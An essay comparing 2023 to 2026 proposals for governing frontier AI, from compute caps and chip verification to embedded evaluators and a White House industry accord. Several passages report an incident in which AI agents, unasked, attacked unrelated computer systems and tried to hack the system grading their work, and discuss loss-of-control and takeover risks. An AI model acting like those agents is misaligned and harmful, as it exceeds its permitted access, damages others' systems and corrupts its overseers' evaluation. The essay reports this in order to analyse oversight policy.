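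The codes could come from new devices in the data centre's network or from confidential computing, a feature of some current chips that lets two parties run an agreed program without seeing each other's data. Harack and colleagues think confidential computing could allow a rapid start. Britain's AI Security Institute has already used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology.

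Baker and colleagues are less confident, because they expect current versions to have security flaws that a determined state could exploit. Ansari adds that confidential computing on current AI chips does not yet support work spread over several chips, and a frontier training run uses thousands.

Researchers similarly disagree about the network devices. Harack and colleagues think developers might build and install them after as little as several months of focused work, but leave open how much large-scale use would cost and how long it would take. Baker and colleagues warn that the strongest versions would require changes to the hardware that connects the chips. The estimate of several months is therefore more believable for a simple device than for a system that could satisfy two rival governments.

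New features inside the chips would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, followed by four more years before enough chips had them. If work had begun in April 2026, the features would become widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari expects that by about 2032 in a pessimistic case, or 2036 in an optimistic one, chipmaking might become too dispersed for governments to impose them.

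Replacing old chips would be faster but expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. By comparison, they found $4.1 million in 2024 grants for one of the main verification hardware designs.

Even perfect equipment could verify only part of what developers must report. It could confirm a model's score on a safety test, but not whether the test measured the danger well. Baker and colleagues also leave most rules on a company's security and ownership outside their study. Human auditors would still have to check those.

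### Starting with inspectors and paperwork

Belfield's plan and the conditional treaty could begin with company reports and audits, while the Pause Button needs chips that count their own operations and resist tampering. Ansari writes that all three depend on mechanisms that do not yet exist at the necessary standard, which is fair for the Pause Button but too sweeping for the other two. The table lists what each proposal could start with and what it would have to wait for.

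| Proposal | Could start with | Would have to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Certification scheme of 2023 | Licences and audits of national regulators | Secure checks of training records |
| ControlAI | Licences and customer checks by cloud providers | Independent proof of FLOP totals |
| Conditional treaty | Sales records, customs data and model tests | Trackers built into chips |
| Belfield | Reports from six companies and data-centre audits | Chips that need several parties' approval |
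| *Keep the Future Human* | Registration and good-faith reports | Secure remote permission and cryptographic proof of FLOP totals |
| Pause Button | A chip registry | Tamper-resistant counters and licences |
| MIRI draft | On-site inspectors and moving chips into monitored sites | A reliable search for small clusters, and monitoring precise enough to keep services running |

Harack and colleagues nevertheless judge that rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today, but could be after five years of serious effort. They set a high standard because they want methods that would work even for secret military computing. Governments could begin sooner if they accepted more uncertainty or let inspectors see more.

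They are more positive about joint projects, which they consider verifiable now because members can see how the project uses its resources. States could therefore check what happened inside a shared laboratory such as MAGIC or GUARD. Verifying MAGIC's monopoly would be much harder, since states would also need proof that nobody is doing the same work elsewhere.

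## Proposals of 2026 centred on developers

In 2026 AI companies and the American government proposed plans that apply mainly to AI developers. These plans need little of the monitoring equipment that the technical studies found missing, because people would do the checking by testing models, reading a company's records or working in its offices. Any rules on chips mostly concern which countries may buy them.

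### Tests before release

In June, Anthropic published a legislative proposal on testing frontier models. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, explained it in an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The model is the Federal Aviation Administration, which can keep an unsafe aircraft on the ground. The proposal has four main parts:

- A qualified outsider would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse.
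- The government could block or reverse a model's release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk. It could use this power only for those four risks, with protections against political favouritism.
- Companies would have to protect their models' parameters from theft and regularly test their own defences.
- Companies would have to report safety incidents in the four areas promptly.

The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.

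The essay gives no figure for the compute threshold, which would only decide which models get tested. Heim and Koessler recommended using compute this way in 2024. Because the threshold would only trigger testing, the company from the earlier example could finish its training run of 10²⁶ FLOP before the government had any power to intervene. Aguirre had warned that a dangerous model might leak or be stolen once it exists, and only the security rules would address that risk.

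Until 2026 Anthropic had asked for much less. It supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that make developers disclose their safety procedures and report incidents. Amodei argues that stricter rules would have been premature in 2023 and 2024, because nobody knew what form the risks would take. Anthropic had found with its own voluntary safety policy that a rigid list of requirements could easily direct 95 per cent of compliance effort to things that hardly matter. The hacking abilities of Mythos then made one of the risks clear. Amodei's reasoning is close to that behind the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would also require evidence before stopping anyone. He accepts that AI may soon become more like nuclear material than like aircraft, and that governments may then need harsher measures, but he would not write those rules yet.

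Under the June essay's rule on chips, democracies would form a coalition whose members shared chips and chipmaking equipment freely and denied both to adversaries. Other countries could join by meeting the coalition's standards, and Amodei hopes the whole world eventually will. O'Keefe and Belfield had proposed much the same bargain. The essay includes no chip registry or facility declarations, so its chip rule would not help enforce its testing rule. If an American developer hid a training run above the threshold, regulators would have to learn of it from the company's staff or suppliers.

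OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* is also a plan for the United States. It would build a national framework on the state safety laws, strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the federal institute that tests models), and prepare the country for AI-related threats to security and public safety. A commentary published in June, the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), objects that the blueprint lists duties without showing that they must be carried out in order, and that OpenAI does not state the prerequisites. The objection seems fair, because two companies cannot, for example, publish comparable transparency reports until somebody has decided what they should measure.

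*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), another American plan, puts its steps in order. Federal agencies and national laboratories would first agree on a scale of hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, similar to the Department of Energy's scale for nuclear facilities. They would publish it within six months, along with the safeguards required at each level. Independent examiners would then check that companies had those safeguards, and companies that hid known risks would face penalties. The rest of the plan depends on this scale, but six months is a short time to settle questions that the safety institutes have struggled with for years.

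### Amodei's three steps

By September, Amodei no longer thought testing finished models was enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for developers to improve their models more slowly.

The first was that AI had advanced far faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A large group of AI agents, without being asked to, attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. They also tried to hack the system grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of more capable agents might take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Other companies, including Anthropic, had had milder incidents.

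A power to block a model's release does little against this kind of accident, which can happen while a company is still training or testing the model. The September plan reaches further back into development. Its three steps are:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outsiders continuing access, much like that of an employee. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents, and helps to assess the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once and asked governments to require it of other companies.
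2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

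The steps need not happen strictly in this order. None of them, as Amodei lists them, includes a compute cap, a chip registry or a facility declaration. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, with outsiders confirming that they had done so. "Pacing the Frontier" is also the title of a statement published in July.

The essay's hope is to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. How sharply developers would have to slow down depends on how near those levels are. If they are T months away at the present speed, and developers want E extra months, then

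permitted speed = present speed × T ÷ (T + E)

Amodei does not define a critical level, but a group of agents that could take over the internet would seem to qualify. If such agents are twelve months away, delaying them by a year means halving the present speed of development. If they are six months away, delaying them by two years means cutting that speed to a fifth. The cut would have to be deeper if AI would otherwise have kept speeding up its own development. Amodei writes that progress "will still seem fast", which may be true even at a fifth of the 2026 rate, but rival companies would be giving up a great deal.

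One or two years is also short compared with the other proposals. It is about what Greenblatt's Plan B would secure, and far less than the ten years in Plan A.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are the newest idea in these plans. The conditional treaty would have let safety institutes test a model at intervals during training. An evaluator working inside the company could also read internal messages, attend meetings and notice that a test had been dropped. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's staff had raised concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face incident, and that executives pressed for faster testing. An outsider who tested only the finished model might never have learned of the dispute.

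Amodei compares the arrangement with banking, where a regulator's staff sometimes work alongside the bank's own. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* adds comparisons with nuclear plants and with the Pentagon, which stations inspectors in weapons factories during production. All three comparisons make voluntary access seem stronger than it is, because those inspectors come from a government that can impose penalties or cancel a contract. METR, the independent evaluator that Amodei gives as an example, has no such power over Anthropic. It can report what it finds, but the company decides what to do. Nolan (2026) calls the access "permanent" in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, but unless a law requires it, the access lasts only as long as Anthropic keeps its promise.

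Amodei calls this step the key to verifying any agreement on pacing. Baker and colleagues pose four questions that help to judge this claim. The first two are whether a developer did the computing it declared and whether that computing followed the rules. An evaluator who can see the developer's computing bills, job records and code could probably answer both, and might do so better than sensors. The third is whether the known data centres did anything else. Anthropic rents most of its chips, so an evaluator there would see Anthropic's jobs but not those of the data centre's other customers. The fourth is whether anyone has a large hidden cluster, which an evaluator cannot answer because evaluators can work only at companies that have let them in.

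Using the evaluators to support an agreement with China raises a further difficulty. The Chinese government would have little reason to trust a report on Anthropic from an American organisation that Anthropic had invited. It might ask to send its own people, but with employee-like access they could learn how to build a frontier model, the danger that Trager and colleagues saw in international inspection. Embedded evaluators are therefore much better suited to establishing trust between American companies than between rival states.

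### The White House accord

Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, six American companies signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which President Trump published as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump signed an order the same day to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Hiscott and Hendrycks explain that "super intelligence" in the accord means AI in general. The term therefore includes ordinary chatbots, which makes the title misleading for anyone who has read the treaty drafts.

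The signatories promised to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models. They would give oversight staff enough authority to keep models from hacking or entering computer systems without permission, as had happened at Hugging Face. Outsiders would assess the companies' controls, and a committee of each board would review internal reports on how they were working. Duball describes the assessment requirements as broad.

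All four points are rules on developers, and they include no limit on training runs and no chip registry. Of the six companies with which Belfield would start a registry, Nvidia, Meta and Alphabet (through its subsidiary Google) signed the accord. Amazon and Microsoft, which rent chips to Anthropic and OpenAI, did not. The accord therefore covers the companies that decide what to train, but not some of the chip providers that could observe the training.

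The government wanted an agreement of this kind. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

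### Promises without penalties

The White House announced no way to enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' record of policing themselves. When asked about misuse, he said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with it. Duball points out that Trump did not name the Federal Trade Commission, which usually pursues American companies for breaking promises to the public.

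Critics were arguing against voluntary duties before the accord appeared. In August the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued in a blueprint that without outside assurance, safety at the frontier depends on promises that developers make for themselves. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* objects that companies decide which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough, and too often put their profits first. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only strong liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. The race matters most here because a company that keeps a burdensome promise falls behind rivals that break theirs, so each company has a reason to do the minimum unless its rivals are punished for breaking their promises.

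In the accord's defence, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that "this is a start" and that the companies would do more. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the commitments legal force, which would make the accord a first draft of a regulation. But Duball reports that Trump still opposed federal legislation on AI and that Congress was at an impasse, so this is far from certain. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the accord in many ways as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but finds that other questions about governing frontier AI remain open.

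Amodei's more developed reply is that companies can push one another towards safety through what Anthropic calls a "Race to the Top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives hiring as an example. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few of these conversations, those companies usually take much more interest in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect.

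A company could plausibly spread practices by example if they are cheap and easy to see. Anthropic's best evidence is that it offered access to evaluators on 12 September and that, according to Amodei, the accord advocated similar steps across the industry by the end of the month. But the companies signed after a widely reported hack and at the President's table, so Anthropic's example may have had little to do with it. Working at half speed would be far harder to spread by example, because the first company to do it would lose customers to the rest. Amodei seems to agree, since the second step of the September plan calls for coordination and government support.

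Existing law may also supply some of the missing penalties. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. The plaintiffs allege that the breach violated California's computer fraud law and that OpenAI cannot use its agents' autonomy as a defence. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that it might face "significant and unpredictable" legal claims. If the plaintiffs win, developers will have a strong reason to control their agents, whatever they have promised. But lawsuits come after the harm, and even Aguirre treated liability as only a stopgap.

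Under Anthropic's June proposal, a developer that failed its tests could not sell its model, a heavy penalty for a company that has spent billions on training. The accord that Anthropic signed three months later includes no similar penalty.

### Speed limits and audits

In November, Amodei turned the September plan into an outline for legislation with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI without people), and pacing of the frontier. Anthropic said it had begun following some of these principles voluntarily and had started working with embedded evaluators.

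The speed limit is the principle closest to a rule on training runs, but it would need a unit other than FLOP, because AI that improves training methods raises capabilities without raising the FLOP total. A better measure might come from the reports proposed in ARI's blueprint. Developers would send the government confidential quarterly reports on how far they had automated their own research and how closely people still supervised it, using figures that an auditor could check. They would also report any material change within four business days. Quarterly reports alone would be too slow, since a regulator would receive only two in the six months that Amodei thought might be left before a much more dangerous incident.

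*A Narrow Path* contains a stricter version of this rule, which bans AI that improves other AI. A speed limit would allow such work and restrict only how far and how fast it goes. This is less burdensome than a ban, but harder to define.

Martin and Kelly, who published the second part of their model on 18 November, want limits that allow verification, reporting and independent audit. Reporting and audit are already possible, at least for companies that cooperate. Verification is harder, and its difficulty depends on who has to be convinced. An American regulator could accept an auditor's opinion on most questions, but a rival government might want independent proof of the FLOP total, which nobody can yet provide without exposing secrets.

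Other lawyers wanted to start with international law. Four days after Amodei's September essay, Koh and Walton (2026) argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that such warnings from company leaders demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI.

Britain has since proposed something in between. On 30 November, Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. These would largely be duties for developers, so the compact would extend the White House accord's approach to other countries. For now, it is a statement of principles with no thresholds.

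### China and the chip rules

The third step of Amodei's plan changed somewhat between September and November. In the September summary, the step was to coordinate with authoritarian governments to the extent possible. The November essay names China and adds that the United States should keep its export controls. These aims are in tension because China objects to the controls, and a government that is short of chips may see an agreement to slow down as a way of keeping it behind. The controls also give the United States something to trade, and Belfield's plan would have used them that way. Amodei would keep them in place during the talks, which leaves China with less to gain.

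The US and Chinese governments have agreed on one small measure, a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomes the White House's steps to set it up, which were announced during a Chinese state visit in September. The 2023 compute-cap treaty also included a hotline, between leaders. A hotline doesn't limit training, and each side chooses what to report. But if a foreign company's agents attacked a government's systems in an incident like the one at Hugging Face, a hotline could help keep that government from mistaking the attack for an act of war.

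### Slowing down or stopping

Andrea Miotti's 2023 proposal for a compute-cap treaty and his *A Narrow Path* would prohibit the AI development that Amodei wants to slow. Miotti and Amodei both fear losing control of AI systems, but they disagree about whether anyone could stop development and whether stopping it would be good.

Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He believes that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI, that its benefits are large, and that careful developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop building it if the company came to believe otherwise. That leaves the decision with a company whose income depends on continuing, a situation that Miotti's licences and bans are meant to end.

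One of Amodei's arguments now partly supports Miotti's position. In the September essay, Amodei writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the day were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little about alignment from studying them. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, researchers could spend a pause studying existing models and would not need to train more capable ones for some time. The case for continuing would then have to rest on the benefits and on China.

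The China argument is strong against a pause by American companies alone, but much weaker against the MIRI draft, which would bind China to the same limits. Amodei's objection to such an agreement would have to be that nobody could verify it or that China would never sign, and both may be true. But the second and third steps of the September plan also need verified limits on rival developers, and a limit on the speed of progress is not obviously easier to check than a ban. An inspector can establish a violation of a ban by finding a forbidden training run, but checking a limit on speed also requires working out whether a permitted run is advancing too fast.

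### Whether the emphasis has moved to developers

The table shows what the main company and White House plans of 2026 would regulate. For Amodei's later plans and the accord, it covers the steps, principles and points as originally listed.

| Plan | Developers | Training runs | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June | Outside tests, security rules, incident reports | Compute threshold for testing | Shared among democracies, denied to adversaries |
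| Amodei, September | Embedded evaluators, common safety standards | Limits on the rate of progress, no FLOP figure | None listed |
| White House accord | Internal controls, outside assessments, board committee | None | None |
| Amodei, November | Risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators | Speed limits and pacing, no FLOP figure | Existing export controls on China |

These plans put more weight on developers than the 2023 treaty or the Pause Button did. Some earlier proposals had also placed obligations on developers. ControlAI and Aguirre both combined them with FLOP limits and rules on chips, and the 2023 certification scheme would have licensed companies as well as their training runs. The 2026 plans differ because they reduce or drop the other layers.

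Not everyone's thinking had changed. The MIRI team's revised draft and *AI 2040*, both published in July 2026, still depend on an agreement between the United States and China. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that Team Human, a public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down, launched in the autumn. The main difference in 2026 was that companies and the White House had begun to write their own plans, alongside the researchers and campaigners who wrote most of the earlier ones.

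Amodei favours starting with developers partly on principle. The November essay argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on choices made by the people who build AI: which safeguards they add against misuse, how carefully they train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. A chip registry cannot improve any of these. Starting with developers is also quicker. The June essay says that legislation takes years while AI advances in months, and a company can admit evaluators without waiting for a law, a treaty or a new kind of chip.

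A less flattering explanation is that companies prefer rules that let them keep building. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of seeking regulation for its own advantage. The June proposal is evidence against the simplest form of that charge, because it would let the government keep Anthropic's own models off the market. But none of these plans sets a FLOP limit for its authors' companies.

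## Which risk each layer is meant to address, compared across the proposals

Leaving a layer out of a plan matters more for some risks than for others. A cap on training may delay a system that nobody could control, but it does little to stop a criminal from misusing a model that already exists.

In the table, "binding" means the rule would be compulsory if governments adopted the proposal, and "voluntary" means states or companies could choose whether to follow it. "Assumed" means the plan relies on a rule somebody else would make, and "absent" means it has no rule. The row for the compute-cap treaty follows the text in Miotti (2023), *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*.

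| Proposal | Chips | Facilities | Training runs | Developers | Research | Risk put first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit, 2023 | Binding | Absent | Assumed | Binding | Absent | Misuse and races |
| Trager and colleagues, 2023 | Voluntary | Binding | Binding | Binding | Absent | No single risk |
| Hausenloy and colleagues, 2023 | Binding | Binding | Binding | Binding | Absent | Loss of control |
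| Miotti, 2023 | Absent | Binding | Binding | Binding | Absent | Loss of control and misuse |
| O'Keefe, 2024 | Binding | Assumed | Absent | Binding | Absent | Misuse and loss of control |
| ControlAI, *A Narrow Path*, 2024 | Binding | Binding | Binding | Binding | Binding for AI systems only | Loss of control |
| Conditional treaty, 2025 | Binding | Binding | Binding | Binding | Absent | Loss of control |
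| Aguirre, 2025 | Binding | Binding | Binding | Binding | Absent | Loss of control |
| Belfield, 2025 | Binding | Binding | Binding | Binding | Absent | Spread to unregulated states |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | Binding | Binding | Binding | Absent | Absent | Loss of control |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Binding | Binding | Binding | Absent | Binding | Loss of control |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Binding | Absent | Absent | Binding | Absent | Misuse and loss of control |
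| Amodei, autumn 2026 | Assumed | Absent | Voluntary, later binding | Voluntary, later binding | Binding for AI systems only | Loss of control |
| White House accord, 2026 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Voluntary | Absent | Loss of control |

Binding rules vary greatly in strength. Belfield would require developers to notify their regulator of a run above 10²⁶ FLOP, while Miotti's treaty would ban a run a hundredth of that size. On research, *A Narrow Path* and Amodei's autumn plan would restrict AI that improves AI, but only the MIRI draft would restrict what people may study. That draft would also place auditors inside some former AI companies to enforce its research rules.

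Koopmanschap and Barten made a similar comparison of eight proposals, but it omits the Pause Button's chip registry and the export controls in *Keep the Future Human*.

### Loss of control

Most proposals that put this risk first rely on limits on training runs. Al Ramiah and colleagues argue against using safety tests as the main trigger for a pause, because nobody can test for a kind of failure that nobody has thought of. Under the conditional treaty and Amodei's June plan, a developer can be stopped because of test results, so both depend much more on the developer layer.

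Supporters of caps disagree about what a cap can achieve. Aguirre concedes that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent a disruptive AGI unless it is quite low, so he relies on licences and liability to address AGI. Scher and colleagues propose a cap a thousand times lower than Aguirre's. They want to stop before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research, because such a system might lead to superintelligence very quickly.

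The proposals also differ on whether anyone may exceed the limit. *Taking control* would let the MAGIC laboratory do so. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Bilge's TAISC draft sets two limits. A joint laboratory could train models above 10²³ FLOP, but nobody could exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The same review describes a framework by Cass-Beggs and colleagues that also sets two limits, but defines them as "tolerable" and "unacceptable" risk instead of FLOP. The MIRI draft provides for no such laboratory during its halt. With an exempt laboratory, there would be only one authorised place where people could lose control of an advanced system, but that could still happen if its staff misjudged the danger.

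### Races

To slow a race between states, each side needs rules it can check on the other's territory. The proposals therefore rely mostly on rules on chips and facilities, because a government can count a rival's chips more easily than it can judge how careful the rival's engineers are.

Countries can also use chip controls to try to win the AI race. O'Keefe, Belfield and Amodei would use them to keep the democracies ahead, which gives China a reason to speed up its own industry. The MIRI draft would instead open American and Chinese clusters to inspectors from both countries.

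Aguirre would begin with an American pause and warn other countries that the United States might lift it if they did not follow. The threat would work only on governments that fear the American programme more than they want their own. Aguirre also argues that countries racing to build AGI are mistaken about what they would gain, because a state that built it would probably not control it. If leaders believed this, they would have much less reason to cheat. Scher and colleagues see companies as caught in a collective action problem, and mention that Elon Musk has said he joined the race because it would happen without him.

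The developer layer matters more for races between companies. Aguirre's strict liability would make rushing expensive for all competitors at once, which the White House accord does not do.

### Misuse

The developer layer is best suited to the risk of misuse. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can use a finished model, so prevention depends on whether its developer tested it, added safeguards and protected its parameters from theft. Amodei's June plan covers testing and protection from theft. It would encourage safeguards indirectly, by letting the government block a model that failed its tests.

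FLOP limits are a poor guide to the risk from specialised models, which can be dangerous without being large. Aguirre suggests that an expert virology system might belong in a stricter risk tier even if it was narrow and took no actions by itself. None of the FLOP limits would cover such a system if its training run was small.

The proposals differ on how much attention misuse deserves. Scher and colleagues think that humanity could probably survive even an unprecedented catastrophe caused by misuse, but that losing control of superintelligence would be irreversible. A halt could keep new dangerous abilities from appearing, but their draft lets existing models stay in use, so people could still do whatever harm those models already make possible.

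### Spread to outsiders

The proposals use different layers to address the spread of AI hardware and the spread of models. Export controls and registries slow the movement of chips, while security rules make it harder to steal a model's parameters. Trager and colleagues relied more on trade restrictions.

The proposals differ more fundamentally on which states count as outsiders. China is an outsider under the plans of O'Keefe, Belfield and Amodei. Under the MIRI draft, China would help run the controls, and the same rules would apply to any state that refused to join.

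### Case one: a dangerous model trained below every threshold

The lowest thresholds in these plans range from 10²¹ FLOP, for the safeguards in Miotti's plan, to 10²⁶ FLOP, for the notifications in Belfield's. If a small team discovered a far more efficient method and trained a dangerous model with 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the training run would fall below all of them. A single H100 could complete it in about 15 days at 40 per cent utilisation.

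Four proposals have a rule that applies:

- Miotti would ban human-level AI and other "highly dangerous" systems whatever their size.
- ControlAI would prohibit certain abilities, including unauthorised replication and autonomous self-improvement.
- Aguirre bases licences below the cap on what a model can do.
- Scher and colleagues would ban superintelligence "by any means", and would also restrict the research behind the new method.

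All four depend on somebody noticing. The MIRI draft's Technical Body could test models from declared training runs, but nobody has to declare a run below 10²² FLOP. Aguirre's liability rules have the same gap, because a developer could avoid the strictest liability by giving credible estimates that the model was small.

O'Keefe's tests would apply only to the largest cloud customers. The conditional treaty and the proposals by Trager and colleagues, Hausenloy and colleagues, Belfield, and Al Ramiah and colleagues have no rule that would cover this team. Amodei's June plan, which uses a compute threshold to select models for testing, doesn't have one either. The White House accord and Amodei's embedded evaluators could cover a small model, but only at a company that takes part.

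A rule could also apply to the company instead of the model. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that American regulation of frontier AI should begin when a developer passes a threshold, such as a set amount of yearly spending on AI research or compute. A large company would have duties for all its models, including the small ones. A team with one H100 would still not be covered, so this approach would help most if efficient new methods come from the companies that already lead.

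### Case two: heavy post-training of an older model

After an agreement takes effect, a company could use 2 × 10²³ FLOP to improve DeepSeek-V3, about 7 per cent of the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train it. Even that small amount could add abilities that the first run did not produce.

The MIRI draft would prohibit this, because the new run is twice its limit for post-training. Aguirre's proposal would add the two runs together, and the total of 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be too small to require reporting. A company that started with a model the size of Grok 4 could double the total computation before reaching Aguirre's cap. The new abilities might put the model in a stricter tier, but a regulator would have to find out about them first.

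According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* would require an application licence for any modification that increased a model's capabilities, with no FLOP threshold. This rule fits the danger better than a FLOP threshold would, but someone would have to measure the increase. Miotti's treaty would not need a separate rule for modifications to DeepSeek-V3, since it would outlaw the model itself.

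The new run that modifies the old model is too small for the training rules of Trager and colleagues, Hausenloy and colleagues and Belfield if a regulator counts only that run's computation. The Pause Button would add up receipts from a run's chips, but a model from before the agreement has no receipts, so its earlier computation would probably count as zero. The conditional treaty leaves the method of counting to the safety institutes. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that researchers disagree about whether a threshold should include post-training. O'Keefe's tests and Amodei's plans might cover a frontier developer that did this work, and the accord would cover its signatories, but none of the three has a specific rule for an outside company that modifies an old model.

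Aguirre's running total and the MIRI draft's separate limit on post-training would work better together than alone. The running total would catch a developer who divided the work into many small runs, which the MIRI draft might miss. The low post-training limit would catch important improvements that use too little compute to noticeably change Aguirre's much larger total.

### Case three: weights already public

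Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without its developer's help. Many models above the MIRI draft's cap are already free to download. The American government could force Mythos and Fable out of public access in June 2026 because Anthropic had not released their weights. A similar order would have no effect on weights that thousands of people had already copied.

Miotti's treaty has the most direct rule, a ban on possession and use, but nobody knows how to enforce it against private copies. Scher and colleagues restrict only large modifications.

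Aguirre would give open-weight models no exemption from safety rules, and would have regulators assume that users will remove any safeguard they can. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B with safeguards, for example, but someone had already leaked a version without them. Aguirre's rule could prevent a dangerous release but could not recall a model that was already out. The proposed compute caps also apply only to companies that create or host models, not to the people who use them.

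The other proposals have no rule that covers copies of a model on private computers. ControlAI's regulator could order a company to shut a model down, and the conditional treaty could pause further development, but neither measure would remove those copies.

Chip rules can still limit how many copies of a model somebody runs. Under the MIRI draft, an unmonitored cluster may have up to 1,280 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 1,000 gigabytes in 8-bit format, so its owner could run it unobserved on 16 H100s. Serving thousands of users or running thousands of agents would take many more chips, and the owner would have to declare a cluster that large. The memory limit therefore gives some protection against large-scale misuse, but very little against a single user with a dangerous question.

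### Case four: more computation when a model is used

A model can become more capable without new training if it has more computing time to reason, or if many copies work together. The agents that attacked Hugging Face's systems were a large group of this kind. A limit on training runs does not cover the computation such a group uses.

Aguirre has the clearest rule, the speed limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second, under which networks that work together count as one system. The computation behind an answer also counts towards the cap of 10²⁷ FLOP. A model the size of Grok 4 would begin with about half of that allowance already used. At the maximum speed it would use up the rest in

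5 × 10²⁶ FLOP ÷ 10²⁰ FLOP per second = 5 million seconds, or about 58 days.

The cap would stop an enormous project that ran for months without much human input, but it would not stop a smaller group of agents from doing serious damage in a week. It is also hard to apply to agents that people direct along the way, because Aguirre's count starts again whenever a human makes a significant change to the input.

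*A Narrow Path* would address the same problem by limiting the computing speed of each data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten put this limit at 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, a tenth of Aguirre's. Aguirre's limit, however, applies to an AI system, which several data centres could run together. The Pause Button's licences would count operations of every kind, so an authority could use them to limit inference, although the plan is about training.

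Other drafts leave more to later decisions. Miotti expects new prompting techniques to reduce the computation that a dangerous system needs, and proposes that states lower the thresholds in response. The treaty's ban on using human-level AI would also apply, provided people could agree that a system had reached that level. The MIRI draft doesn't cap inference, but its Technical Body could restrict how fast chips run. Scher and colleagues also want that body to watch for new ways of prompting old models. But if one of those methods made a widely used model dangerous, governments might have to switch off the chips that ran it.

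The proposals by Trager and colleagues, Hausenloy and colleagues, O'Keefe, and Belfield set no specific limit on the computation used to run a model. The conditional treaty leaves open whether this computation would count toward its threshold. Amodei's evaluators and the controls in the White House accord are useful here because a developer can see how much computation its own agents use and what they do with it. The developer cannot see this when an open-weight model runs on someone else's chips.

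### Case five: a state that stays outside

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the next closest country would probably catch up within a couple of years. An agreement between the two would therefore still need a policy towards other countries.

The proposals by Hausenloy and colleagues, O'Keefe, Belfield, Aguirre, and Al Ramiah and colleagues, and Amodei's June proposal, would all deny chips to at least some outsiders. Trager and colleagues would restrict trade, and Miotti expected sanctions to support *A Narrow Path*. The conditional treaty's sales records might reveal that an outsider was buying chips, but they would not prohibit the sales. Miotti's 2023 treaty and the White House accord have no rule on such sales. Amodei's November plan would keep the existing American controls on China.

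The MIRI draft goes furthest, requiring members to get permission before selling outsiders any chip made with a 28-nanometre or more advanced process, not just AI chips. These include the processors in most modern phones and laptops, so staying outside the treaty could harm a country's whole economy. That would give countries a strong reason to join, but it would also heavily penalise those with no plans to build advanced AI.

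If an outsider tried to build superintelligence, a member could launch cyberattacks, seize the chips or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. The member would have to state publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop. It could not use the attack to take territory or change the government. Members would promise not to treat such an attack as aggression or retaliate for it.

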